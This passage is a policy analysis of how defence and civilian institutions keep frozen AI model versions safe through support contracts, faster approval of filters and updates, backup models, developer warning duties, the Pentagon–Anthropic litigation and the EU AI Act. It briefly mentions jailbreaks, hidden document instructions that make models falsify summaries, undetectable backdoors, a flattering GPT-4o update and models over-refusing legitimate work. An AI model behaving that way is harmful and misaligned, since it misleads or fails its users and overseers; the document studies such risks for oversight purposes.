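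A new model can also be ready much sooner than a new bomber engine, so the operator has less excuse to wait. It still has to pay for tests and for adapting its tools.

### What a model contract could borrow

The institution should buy support before it needs it. By April 2014 the Navy had tens of thousands of machines that it couldn't do without and only one possible supplier of support. An institution with a frozen model will be in the same weak position, because only the developer can train a true successor or explain much about the old version's training. It can agree the price of extra years in the original contract, while it can still choose another model. The contract should also specify what the support includes, which could be investigating reported flaws, testing the old version against new jailbreaks and supplying updated filters.

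Banning extended support is a poor way to make people migrate. The Navy tried it in 2013 and then had to buy the support anyway. A waiver with a real end date is more promising. Under the 2016 order, any extension past a fixed limit has to go to a more senior official, and that rule is worth copying. For a model, the waiver should also name the flaw, the tasks it affects and the controls that make it tolerable. If one of those controls fails, the waiver should end early.

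An end date is believable only if the institution can operate without the system. The Navy threatened disconnection several times, but it could hardly cut off a ship's command system that had no substitute. The contract should therefore require a fallback, such as a second approved model or a rehearsed way of doing the work by hand.

A system's first budget should include money for its replacement. At $91 a machine, another year of XP support always looked cheaper than moving to a new system. The Navy's orders set deadlines but left each programme to find the funds. An institution that buys a model could set aside enough at the start to test a successor and adapt the tools and instructions around it. It would lose little if it never needed the money. Without that money, the system's manager has a reason to ask for a waiver every year.

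Where a flaw can't be fixed, the operator should cut the connections that make it dangerous. This also protects other systems. GAO warned that an insecure old system can endanger a secure new one connected to it. But people often misjudge how isolated a system is. Several programme officials felt safe because their weapons had no direct link to the internet, yet an attacker may also be able to get in through a radio or radar receiver. Every outside document a language model reads is a similar way in, so the operator has to trace where those documents come from as well as which networks the model is on.

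Finally, the contract should say who may declare a flaw closed. The programme for the weapon with 19 uncorrected vulnerabilities relied on a contractor to fix them and apparently didn't check that it had. If an integrator says that a new filter stops a jailbreak, someone who works for neither the integrator nor the developer should retry the jailbreak on the system in service.

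## How can an approval allow for safety updates?

A contract can require a developer to supply fixes for years, but the operator still needs an official's approval before installing them. In the US Department of War, approval can take longer than a developer needs to release its next model. In January 2026 the department's leadership set a target that would cut the wait to a few weeks.

### The 30-day target

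In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Officials buying models in future must treat this as a primary criterion. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that the department may give more weight to the speed of a company's updates when choosing between bidders.

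Hegseth also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He asked for faster "reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's authorization. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he didn't explain what he meant by alignment.

Ordinary approvals take much longer than 30 days. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School paper, puts an authorization to operate at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army also needs a separate assessment before moving a system from its office network into the field. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives 12 to 18 months for a single authorization. It also cites a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported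 a time under six months. The estimates may differ because they cover different systems, but even the shortest is about three times the 30-day target.

In June the president added an instruction that makes quick updates harder. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to speed up their purchasing within 120 days. It also directs them to ensure that no company can materially modify a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A supplier that changes a model the day after learning of a jailbreak could break that rule, so its safest course is to leave the approved version alone.

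The 30-day target also does little for an institution that keeps its old model. The 30 days start when a developer releases a new model, not when someone finds a flaw. A better filter for a two-year-old version isn't a new model, so the target doesn't require anyone to approve it quickly.

### New models on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for using commercial AI models on unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public sector business, as saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the portal in April, "only eight weeks" after commercial customers got it. Dahut credited Google's decision to serve the government from its commercial cloud instead of separate data centres. Eight weeks is fast for the department, but it is nearly twice the target,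 even though Google was upgrading a product the portal already offered.

ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and in June one of its officials expected a launch in early July. The service opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official called the preparation "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for a model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Much of this work is for a new supplier's first model, so later updates should take less time.

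ChatGPT's model was out of date when it opened on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that users got GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6 Terra and promised it "soon". Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reports that federal customers could use GPT-5.4 through Amazon's cloud services from June, so the portal's users waited at least two months longer.

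The Army has since tried to shorten the process with software called Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Vendors can submit code even before they have a contract. Automated tests check it against the Army's security standards, and vendors learn almost immediately what to fix. The Army also plans to add advanced AI models to help prioritize repairs. Gatekeeper could save weeks for an integrator that wants to install a new filter, but its code scan doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the filter stops or how often it blocks legitimate work.

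### How delay adds up

Suppose people find four serious flaws a year in a frozen model, at random times. The average number of open flaws is again λ × W, where λ is the number found per year and W is the exposure window in years. If the flaws turn up independently, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 1 − e^(−λW).

| Exposure window | Average number of open flaws | Chance that at least one is open |
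|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 86% |
| Two months | About 0.67 | 49% |
| 30 days | About 0.33 | 28% |

If nobody fixes any of them, about 12 are open after three years.

The window between finding a flaw and installing the fix includes more than the approval. Suppose the developer takes six weeks to train a corrected model, officials take four months to approve it, and the host takes two weeks to install it. The window is then six months. If officials took one month instead, the window would fall to three months and the average number of open flaws to one. With no approval step, the window would still be two months.

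A filter can shorten the window much more because nobody has to wait for a new model. If filters can contain three of the four flaws each year within two weeks, while the fourth needs a new model and takes the full six months, the average is 3 × 14/365 + 1 × 0.5, or about 0.6 open flaws. That is slightly better than replacing the whole model within two months every time. The benefit depends on the filters working, and a contained flaw can reopen if someone finds a way round the filter.

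### Changes approved in advance

An official can approve a type of change before anyone needs it. The operator and the developer write down which changes they may make, which tests each change must pass and how they will reverse it. The official reviews this plan and signs it along with the original authorization. When a jailbreak appears, staff make a change of the permitted type, test it, install it if it passes, and send the results to the official. If the change fails or is of a different type, they need a new approval.

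For example, a plan could let the operator add text patterns to an input filter. Each new pattern would have to block at least 95 per cent of a set of variations on the reported jailbreak. The updated filter could block no more than ten of 2,000 legitimate requests that the filter allowed on the day of signing. Staff could run both tests in an afternoon.

Staff should compare each update with the original filter, not only with the previous update. Otherwise, ten updates could each block ten more legitimate requests, and the filter would end up refusing 5 per cent of legitimate work without failing a test. The plan should also have an end date, because the test set of legitimate requests becomes less realistic as the operator's work changes.

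This kind of plan fits the president's memorandum fairly well, because the government knows about the change and has approved it, even if the official signed months earlier. The memorandum doesn't mention advance approvals, so the contract should say that both sides read it as allowing them.

New weights are much harder to approve in advance because nobody can predict every answer that a round of training will change. The parties can still agree on the tests and pass marks ahead of time, so that evaluators can start testing a corrected model the day the developer delivers it instead of spending weeks negotiating what to measure.

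### Separate approvals for weights and safeguards

Some of the delay arises because one authorization has to cover several different questions. Kane and Chaudhry want the department to separate security accreditation, which establishes whether a system would endanger the network that hosts it, from capability evaluation, which establishes whether the model does what its vendor claims and how it fails. They would make a quick, provisional accreditation the default for models that change often, but would require a capability evaluation for every model. This would speed up the checks on servers and accounts, which change little from one model to the next.

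Courtney suggests that GenAI.mil could have one authorization for the whole platform instead of one for each model. The department already has too many agents to review individually. By April 2026, users had built more than 100,000 on the portal, and reviewing each for just one hour would take about 55 person-years. But a platform authorization shows only that the shared servers and controls are acceptable, not that any particular agent can safely use a mailbox without supervision.

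An operator of a frozen model could approve the safeguards separately from the weights. One document would name the exact model file and the evaluation used to approve it. A second would cover the filters, monitoring and tool limits, and an official could amend it without reopening the first. This is reasonable because adding a filter doesn't change the weights.

The main danger is that each office assumes the other has dealt with a problem. The evaluators might rely on a strong filter and accept a model that is easy to jailbreak. A year later, another office might loosen the filter to reduce false alarms without knowing that the model's approval depended on it. The first document should therefore state the minimum protection the model needs, and anyone who wants to go below it should have to return to the official who approved the model.

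### Retesting what a change could affect

Once the operator has separated the parts of a system, it can choose tests to suit each change, much as NIST does for encryption modules.

| Change | What it can affect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New text pattern in a filter | Requests that match the pattern | The reported jailbreak and a fixed set of legitimate requests |
| Retrained classifier | Which requests and answers get through | Old and new jailbreaks, and legitimate requests from each group of users |
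| New system prompt | Every answer | All tests of the model's behaviour |
| New weights on the same servers | Every answer | All tests of the model's behaviour, but not the security of the unchanged network |

Some researchers would sort updates by their purpose. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article about research by the Future Society, a policy organisation, proposes a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features or extend a model to new platforms. Minor performance improvements could get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety updates.

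The research behind this proposal covered 143 changelogs that five developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. About 61 per cent of the updates could have increased large-scale risks, for instance by adding features, and only 4.8 per cent focused on safety or security. An institution that accepts every update to get the safety fixes will therefore also get many changes unrelated to safety. It would be better off with a contract that lets it receive the fixes separately, where the developer can do this.

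An update's purpose is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, though. Training a model to resist jailbreaks can also make it worse at other tasks, as happened with Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters. An operator can safely test an update less when it can affect only a few requests, but not just because the developer calls it a safety update.

### Approvals that several agencies share

When one part of the government has tested a model thoroughly, others often start again instead of using its results. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would carry out a separate evaluation and would not have to read the Air Force's evidence. Kane and Chaudhry likewise report that "reciprocity" often still means repeating the old review in full.

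Courtney proposes a joint board with three routes to approval. Chatbots, document summaries and office automation would go through automated security scans and performance tests within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis, logistics and maintenance would get a 15-day review, in which a second service relies on the first one's certification and checks how the model fits its own systems. Weapons, targeting and combat systems would still need the full evaluation. Each model would come with a standard file recording its origins, training data, software, licences and the results of attacks on it.

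These times would beat or come close to the 30-day target for most office work. But Courtney puts document summaries on the fastest route, and automated scans may not detect a model that falsifies summaries when a document contains hidden instructions. The board should consider who writes the documents, what tools the model has and what decisions depend on the summaries, and send some summarisers to a slower route.

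Shared approval also spreads mistakes. Suppose an evaluation team has a 70 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw. If two such teams work independently, there is a 9 per cent chance that both miss it. If the second agency accepts the first team's report without running any tests, the chance of missing the flaw stays at 30 per cent. The second agency should therefore accept the shared results and use some of the time it saves to run different tests, especially of new jailbreaks. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's testing manual doesn't yet require testing against deliberate attacks as a formal stage, so another service may have certified a model without it.

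Agencies may be able to share some of the testing. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a June 2026 order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. This process could save other agencies some work, although it covers only one kind of danger.

### A tested replacement held ready

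An operator with a second approved model can stop using a faulty one without interrupting its work. Beforehand, the operator has to put the second model through the same evaluation, adapt its instructions and tools for that model, and regularly give it a share of real tasks so that staff know how it behaves. When a serious flaw appears in the main model, the operator moves the affected work to the second, which gives the developer and the evaluators time for a proper repair.

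The Pentagon learned the value of having more than one model available when it fell out with Anthropic. In September 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). About six months after the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael estimated that it had moved 90 per cent of its classified work to other models. By then, the department had authorized eight AI vendors for its most highly classified networks, up from one before May. It now has more choice, but an authorized vendor's model isn't a ready replacement until someone has tested it on the job in question.

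A replacement helps less if it has the same flaws as the original. Suppose serious flaws make each of two models unusable 10 per cent of the time. If the flaws are unrelated, both models are out of service together only 1 per cent of the time. If shared flaws cause half of each model's downtime, both are out about 5 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks often work on several models, so the operator should test each new jailbreak on both. A model from another company is less likely to repeat the first one's faults than a successor from the same developer, but adapting the tools to it usually takes more work.

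The operator also has to keep the replacement model current. If it is left untouched for three years, it becomes another frozen version with its own unexamined flaws. A small institution may not be able to afford to evaluate two models, and doing the work by hand may be a more realistic fallback.

### The case against speed

A hurried approval can let in a model worse than the one it replaces. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. One user wrote about stopping their medication after a spiritual awakening, and the model answered that it was proud of them. OpenAI could reverse the update on its own service, but the operator of a closed network would have to notice the problem itself, and could go back quickly only if it had kept the old version ready to run.

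The Pentagon has few people to catch such a problem before a model enters service. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office responsible for AI governance and assurance lost staff while it was building clearer testing procedures. Congress had authorized a joint evaluation team and a testing sandbox, but by August 2026 their deadlines had passed and neither existed. The Barrier Removal Board can waive a test, but then the department doesn't get the information the test would have produced.

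Time also limits how rare a failure evaluators can find. If experts have to check each answer by hand and can manage 100 a day, they can check 2,000 in 20 working days. If they find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar tasks is below about 0.15 per cent. In 120 working days they could check 12,000, and finding no failures would lower that limit to about 0.025 per cent. More staff or automated marking would help, but a model that marks answers also makes mistakes.

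Replacing a model also means losing the evidence gathered from its use. Suppose an operator reviews 10,000 of its model's tasks a month, and the model makes a dangerous error once in 50,000 tasks. If the operator keeps the model for a year, it has about a 91 per cent chance of seeing the error. If it switches models every month, its chance of seeing a given model's error is about 18 per cent. An institution that always follows the 30-day target could therefore learn little about each of its models before replacing it, even though they would all be very modern.

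None of this justifies leaving a known flaw unfixed until the paperwork is finished. The operator has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm that further tests could prevent. Suppose the old model's flaw causes two incidents a month, and the evaluators want another month to test its replacement. They estimate a 10 per cent chance that the extra tests would reveal a new flaw that would otherwise cause 12 equally bad incidents before anyone noticed it. Waiting would prevent 1.2 incidents on average but allow two, so the operator should switch now. If a filter can first reduce the old flaw to one incident every two months, waiting would allow only 0.5 incidents on average, so the operator should wait.

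Quick approval is more useful for filters and tool limits than for new weights, because these fixes leave time to test the weights properly. The Pentagon could apply its 30-day limit to such fixes, counting from the day someone reports a flaw. Thirty days would be a sensible deadline for getting a new model to the evaluators.

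## Who is responsible for a frozen model in US defence and government use?

A deadline for approving a fix is useless if nobody who can act on the flaw hears about it. This can easily happen in US defence work, because the developer, who is often the first to learn of a flaw, can't access the running model, and the operator, who can switch the model off immediately, may never hear that this is necessary.

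### What each party knows and controls

| | Usually knows | Can change | Has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, and flaws in related versions | Future versions | Whatever its contract requires |
| Integrator | The instructions, documents and tools around the model | Those instructions, documents and tools | Deliver the system its contract describes |
| Host | The servers, accounts and security logs | Filters and monitoring, and the model file once officials approve a new one | Run the system within its authorization |
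| Authorizing official | The test results and the flaws listed in the approval file | Whether the system may run, and on what conditions | Judge the remaining risk and accept or refuse it |
| Operating unit | The model's real tasks and its everyday mistakes | Who uses the model, and for what | Follow the conditions of the authorization |

The developer knows most about how the model fails. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes a January e-mail to the department from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the limits Anthropic proposed came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic couldn't see what the department's users typed, so it couldn't tell which of those failures mattered on a defence network. The operating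 unit knows exactly what work the model does, but may not know that researchers recently broke a related version.

A developer that tries to find out how its model is used can also get into trouble. An Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a comment to one of the department's software vendors. Under Secretary Emil Michael's memorandum of 2 March cited this as evidence of the company's "hostile posture". According to the court, the record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, objected to the operation or had some other concern. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection. A developer with a new safety finding would need to ask similar questions to work out whom to warn and how urgently, and might well hesitate after this episode.

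Warnings can also get lost. Suppose a warning has to pass from the developer to the integrator, then to a security office, and then to the authorizing official. If each handover happens promptly nine times in ten, the official receives the warning promptly in about 73 per cent of cases. If the developer can also contact the official directly, and that also works nine times in ten, the figure rises to about 97 per cent, provided the two routes fail independently.

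Users also have to report faults to the developer, and secrecy makes that harder. If a unit notices that the model leaves warnings out of its summaries, the best examples are probably classified, and the developer can't reproduce the fault without an example. Someone in government would have to write an unclassified document that triggers the same mistake and send that, which takes time and some skill.

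### A continuing duty for the developer

There is a good case for making the developer responsible for warnings throughout a version's life. The developer trained the model, sees attacks on all its other customers, and can test a stored copy without touching the one in service. A useful warning can be short, but it has to name the affected versions, describe what triggers the flaw and suggest what the operator could do in the meantime.

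Supplying a fix is a much heavier duty. If the flaw is in the weights, the developer has to train a new model, and the department has to test it. Even checking old versions for flaws can take a lot of work. A developer that releases four versions a year and supports each for five years has 20 versions to check. If 50 serious jailbreaks appear each year and an engineer needs a day to try one on one version, the checks take 1,000 days a year, which is full-time work for four to five engineers. Automated tests would reduce this considerably. A large AI company could afford it either way, but it would reasonably want to be paid, as Microsoft was for Windows XP.

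The main weakness of relying on the developer is that the developer can't make anyone act. Even if it sent an accurate warning and offered a corrected model on the same day, the flawed version might still run for another year.

A duty to warn also shouldn't become a right to approve operations. In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its usage limits, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, a commander would understandably object to having to call a company for an exception. A warning about a flaw leaves the decision with the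 commander, so the department has much less reason to object to it.

### The official who accepted the risk

Another answer is that the authorizing official is responsible for the remaining risk, having accepted it in writing. The official has the legal power to stop the system, knows more than the developer about its purpose, and can compare the danger of a bad answer with the danger of having no model. A private company has neither the information nor the authority to make that comparison for a military unit.

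The federal appeals court in Washington took a similar view of the department's leaders when it ruled for the government in September. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But the judges were discussing which suppliers to exclude, not who is responsible for a flaw in a model.

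An official can accept only the risks they know about. Suppose the approval file estimates one dangerous error in 100,000 tasks, and the official finds that tolerable. A year later, researchers discover a way to hide instructions in documents, which raises the rate to one in 5,000 for a unit that reads foreign files. The official never accepted this risk, which is 20 times as high, but if nobody tells them about it, others can keep citing the original approval.

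Responsibility shifts to the official once they receive a clear warning, because they can then make an informed decision to limit the model's tasks, order a new filter, withdraw the authorization or accept the higher risk. The department should require a written answer by a fixed date. Otherwise, an official can in effect accept the new risk by ignoring the warning, without having to explain why.

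Even an informed official may lack the expertise to judge what a new jailbreak means for a particular system. The GAO found in its work on weapons that secrecy can also hide the flaws of connected systems from the people responsible for them. If the official misjudges the risk, soldiers and civilians who never accepted it may suffer too.

### The government contractor defence

American courts have already had to decide when a military supplier is liable for a design the government approved. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot who survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but then drowned. His father sued the manufacturer and argued, among other things, that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

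The court held that a supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The defence exists because the government is entitled to make trade-offs in designing military equipment, such as between safety and combat performance. If juries could hold contractors liable for the government's choices, contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices. The court added the condition about warnings because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers, since revealing one might lose them the contract and keeping quiet would carry no risk.

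A developer of a frozen model might have trouble meeting even the first condition. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If those helicopters have hatches that open outwards, the government hasn't shown any particular interest in that feature, and the manufacturer can't use the government's approval as a defence. An agency that buys a commercial model by its snapshot name is in much the same position. Claude Gov is a harder case, since Anthropic makes it for national security customers and responds to the department's feedback. But nobody in government specifies its weights or could identify which weights produce a given mistake. The department could approve one exact file, identified by its fingerprint, without having chosen any of the faults in it.

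Suppose a developer meets the first two conditions. It delivers a model in January, learns of a serious jailbreak in June, and the jailbreak contributes to a fatal accident in October. On a narrow reading, the developer has also met the third condition, because it knew of no such danger to warn about in January, and the government approved the design with all the information the developer had at the time.

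That reading fits badly with the reason for the condition. From June, the department kept using the model without knowing what the developer knew. If a supplier could safely stay silent at that point, it would have the same bad incentive that worried the court. The injured person's lawyers could also argue that the failure to warn in June was a wrong separate from the approved design. A court's decision is hard to predict, but a developer that sends a dated warning is in a much stronger position than one that doesn't. If the department reads the warning and keeps the model in service anyway, the government has clearly made the trade-off itself.

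The *Boyle* defence is weakest as an incentive when the developer doesn't know of a flaw because it never looked. The third condition covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, so a developer that stops testing a version on delivery will find fewer flaws, and have less to disclose, than one that keeps testing. If the government wants old versions tested, it can't rely on *Boyle* and has to ask for the tests in the contract.

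*Boyle* also matters only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Members of the armed forces generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, which is one reason such cases are brought against manufacturers. The injured person may never learn that a language model was involved, because the logs may be classified and several people may have handled a faulty summary before anyone acted on it. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to report flaws while the model is still in use.

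### What Congress and the Pentagon have asked for

Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a policy for securing its AI systems against threats such as tampering and jailbreaks. Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and computer security standards for AI that the department buys, which would bind companies through their contracts. Section 1533 requires a joint team to develop a common way to assess the models the department uses.

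The assessment team is probably the most important of these for frozen models. It could keep a list of the versions in service and give developers one place to send warnings about them, even if the developers weren't allowed to know which units used the model. But Kane and Chaudhry reported that the team still didn't exist in August 2026.

Security standards for suppliers make it harder to steal the weights or tamper with them before delivery. But a company could follow all of these standards and still have no one to notify when it discovers a new jailbreak.

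The department's own contract rules have so far focused on its freedom to use models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. That provision lets the department choose the model's tasks, but it doesn't cover what a developer should do when it finds that the model performs one of them dangerously. The president's June memorandum forbids material modifications to models without the government's knowledge and approval, but it doesn't oblige anyone to offer a necessary modification.

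### Updates from a supplier the government distrusts

An operator will accept a safety update only if it broadly trusts the developer's account of what changed. That trust broke down between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

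The department first feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it had no evidence for this. By the summer it was instead emphasising new models, arguing that the company could secretly change one before delivery to suit its own moral and policy views, whatever the contract said. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this argument as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation simply by accepting the department's terms.

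By this argument, an operator's distrust of its supplier makes a frozen model look more attractive. The supplier can't tamper with the version in service, so the operator suspects only the replacement, even when the replacement fixes a dangerous flaw.

The fear of a tampered replacement is reasonable on technical grounds. The department's tests can catch many careless mistakes, but they would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger only the saboteur knows.

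But any developer could plant a backdoor. The department conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left it arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic in particular. Judge Rita Lin found no clear basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The department's own conduct also made the fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" in their contract talks. Government officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

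On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The statute defines this as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin's findings are strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic could control a running model, but weaker evidence about a future delivery, because nobody can prove that a company will never misuse its position.

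The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a more broadly worded statute. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, operation or maintenance so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority relied on Claude's trained-in restrictions, its past refusals, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. That dispute had left the department unsure whether the model would do what it needed.

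The majority's concern applied even without a remote off switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas telling the parties in May to forget about "the kill switch in real time", because the department still worried that the model was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, called the model a "fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason to test every model carefully and have a substitute ready, but a much weaker reason to exclude one supplier, since the department's other models are unpredictable too. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust, and pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines".

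The ruling's effect on future safety updates depends largely on how broadly courts read "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority judged Anthropic's conduct without requiring a bad motive. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only arranging, operating or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean only declining to grant something.

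Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. In her view, Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile actors who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department considers unreasonable.

Suppose a developer trains a replacement that resists a new jailbreak but also refuses 2 per cent more of a unit's legitimate requests. The majority's definition, read literally, could cover this, because the developer has deliberately changed the model so that it declines some of what the government asks. A cautious developer might then make its government models refuse less, or offer fewer updates.

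One case about a bitter contract dispute probably doesn't justify that much caution. Before excluding a supplier under the 2018 act, an agency head must also determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. For an unwanted update, the obvious measure is for the department to test the new model and decline to install it. The developer can protect itself further by listing the requests the new model will probably refuse. A change the department knows about and has tested isn't secret, even if some users dislike it.

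The government's supporters have a fair point about limits on use. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government in the appeal, criticised the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for giving too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander needs to know in advance what a model will refuse to do. This is a reason to settle usage limits before a contract begins and to test refusals before a model enters service, but it gives the department no reason to turn down information about flaws.

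The courts have also treated the two designations differently while the cases continue. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that in April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, two weeks after Lin had blocked the other. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It was still open in November, and the broader reading stands for now.

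### Dividing the duties by contract

The most practical arrangement is a contract that assigns each task to whoever can perform it, because neither the developer nor the official can take on the whole responsibility. The contract can require the developer to test the frozen version against new attacks and report what it finds, the integrator to remove a dangerous tool, the host to install a filter, and the official to answer each warning by a deadline.

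But the contract has to bind everyone in the chain. The department used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and those partners agreed to the usage policy for defence work. If the developer promises to warn only its direct customer, the warning may never reach the department. The department could require each partner to pass warnings on, and could give the developer a cleared government contact. It could also state that asking about the general kind of work a model does will not be treated as interference by the developer.

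A contract can break down while the operator still depends on it. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation in February, he told the company to keep providing its services for up to six months while the department moved to other suppliers. Claude therefore remained in use after the relationship had collapsed. A flaw found during those months would have been as dangerous as one found the year before, but the two sides had strong reasons to communicate less. The duty to warn should last until the operator has removed the last copy, even if the parties are suing each other.

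Bargaining also excludes the people whom a bad answer from the model could harm. The department wants freedom of use and the developer wants the sale, so both may accept weak safety terms to close a deal. Congress could set minimum terms that the parties can't negotiate away. An obligation to report serious known flaws would be the easiest of these to justify because it costs so little.

Some frozen models come with no supply contract. An agency can download a model's published weights from a public website, and the developer may never know. Nobody has promised to warn the agency about problems, so it has to watch for public notices itself or pay an integrator to do so. Otherwise, its authorizing official is relying on test results that may have been out of date for years.

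## What does civilian law require for versions already in use?

A hospital or recruitment firm that keeps an old model version usually has much less bargaining power than a defence department, so it depends more on general law. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several of the Act's rules and dates.

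The Act puts most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. An integrator that builds a model into a product is therefore usually the provider of that product, and the operator is the deployer. The model's developer has separate duties if the model is general-purpose, meaning it can perform many different tasks, as language models can.

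The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight.

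| Date | AI Act rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed purposes, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

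### Duties after the sale of a high-risk system

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. Releasing a new version therefore doesn't end the provider's duty to monitor the old one. The 2026 amendment replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

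If the provider has reason to think that a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform the deployers, according to *Article 20* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and alert the authorities. A new jailbreak could trigger these duties because the requirements cover resistance to attack. The provider could respond by adding a filter, removing a tool or supplying a new model.

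Deployers must also monitor the system, follow its instructions for use, tell the provider about risks and suspend use if the system becomes dangerous. They must keep its logs for at least six months. Anthropic took slightly longer than that to find its January incident.

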